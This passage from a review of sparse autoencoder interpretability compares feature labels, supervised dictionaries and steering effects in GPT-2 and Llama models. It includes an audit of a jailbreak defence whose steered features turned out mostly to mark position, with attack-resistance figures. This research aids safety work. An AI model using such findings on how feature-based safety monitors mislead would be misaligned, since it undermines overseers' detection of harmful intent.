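Labels were also a poor way to choose between features. Layer 18 had five features whose labels mentioned coffee or cafés, and the researchers could not tell them apart using words chosen to match each label. Three features in different layers shared the label "references to coffee" but fired on different parts of a text about coffee and had different effects when steered.

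Ronge and colleagues acknowledge that they chose illustrative examples, so their results don't measure how often labels or steering fail. Their autoencoders are also far narrower than the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet, which could affect how specific the features are. They argue that even a few easily found failures are a concern because safety-critical uses need reliability.

### Comparison with features built from known concepts

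Steering is easier to judge when researchers know exactly what a correct intervention would do. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) meets this condition in GPT-2 Small by using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Three attributes describe each sentence: the recipient's name, the repeated name, and which of the two names comes first.

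They built a supervised dictionary, meaning a set of features calculated from known labels. The vector for "the recipient is Mary" is the average activation over sentences where this is true, minus the average over all sentences:

**u**_Mary = average(**x** when the recipient is Mary) − average(**x**)

To change the recipient from Mary to Anna, the edit subtracts **u**_Mary and adds **u**_Anna. The result is then compared with the effect of inserting activations from a real sentence about Anna. Edit accuracy is the share of cases in which both interventions lead to the same next word. This is a stricter standard than asking whether the output seems related to a feature's label.

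Makelov and colleagues then tried to make the same edits by removing one autoencoder feature and adding another. In one version, they chose whichever active features brought the activations closest to the target, ignoring what the features seemed to mean. In the other, they chose the features whose firing best matched the relevant name or position, as measured by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

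Standard autoencoders did much worse than the supervised dictionary. TopK autoencoders were competitive with it, especially when the researchers ignored the features' meanings. A feature's activations therefore don't have to match a concept for the feature to be useful for controlling the model, and choosing features by that match can make control worse.

They also measured how much of the original activation each edit replaced. Without this measurement, an autoencoder with one feature for every combination of names and positions could seem to change only the recipient while overwriting everything. Ordinary steering could have the same problem if researchers check only for the effect they expect.

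These favourable results came from autoencoders trained on the task's own sentences. Standard autoencoders trained on general web text did even worse at editing than those trained on the task. Names and positions are also far easier than deception to change in isolation, so a supervised dictionary for deception would be hard to build.

### When activations and effects disagree

A feature can have a clear trigger and an unrelated effect because an autoencoder learns the feature's encoder weights and direction separately. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compared both with a model's vectors for input and output tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, many early features had encoder weights that matched a group of related input tokens, but almost none had directions that promoted a group of related output tokens. The pattern reversed in late layers. An early feature may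 therefore be a good detector even if steering it has no recognisable effect on the model's words.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by scoring features in two ways. The input score measures how well the words that a feature's direction promotes match the text that activates the feature. The output score measures how well those words match what the model writes under steering. Features with high output scores steered the model much better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective even when they seemed relevant to the concept.

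The same gap appears at the level of whole autoencoders. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared 90 autoencoders and found a rank correlation of about 0.30 between interpretability and usefulness for steering. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable autoencoder in a random pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, versus 50% by chance.

When a feature fires as its label predicts but steering it fails, the label may still be right. The steering strength or layer may be unsuitable, or the feature's direction may be close to many others. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found that similarity to neighbouring directions partly predicted how much steering a feature needed. In deep layers, the amount needed exceeded the largest they tried. Failing to steer a feature at one strength is therefore weak evidence that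 the model doesn't use it.

The opposite case is more misleading, because successful steering can make a wrong label look right. The clearest example comes from Lin and colleagues, who audited a jailbreak defence and found that 21 of its 25 features were position markers. They steered with those 21 and with the other four separately, and measured how often the model resisted a type of jailbreak that they had not used to select the features.

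| Steering | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|
| None | 51.1% |
| The 21 position features | 91.1% |
| The 4 content features | 50.4% |
| A random direction, as strong as the position features | 63.0% |

Steering the position features made the model much safer, and comparison with a random direction shows that a general disturbance explains only part of the improvement. Someone labeling the features by this effect would probably call them "harmful intent", even though they mark position and would be useless for detecting harmful intent.

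Switching a feature off where it naturally fires avoids part of this problem, because the test then depends on both what activates the feature and what the feature does. Liu and Deng did this with features whose directions promote a group of related words. In the text that activated each feature most strongly, they measured how much switching it off changed the model's score for the word it promotes most. For comparison, they switched off a feature that fired at the same position but did not promote a related group of words. The feature that promoted related words had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer.

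This shows that the features contribute to the model's output in text where they are normally active. But Liu and Deng chose them because they promote closely related words, often variants of a single word such as "trust", so the test provides little evidence about features labeled "deception" or "reasoning".
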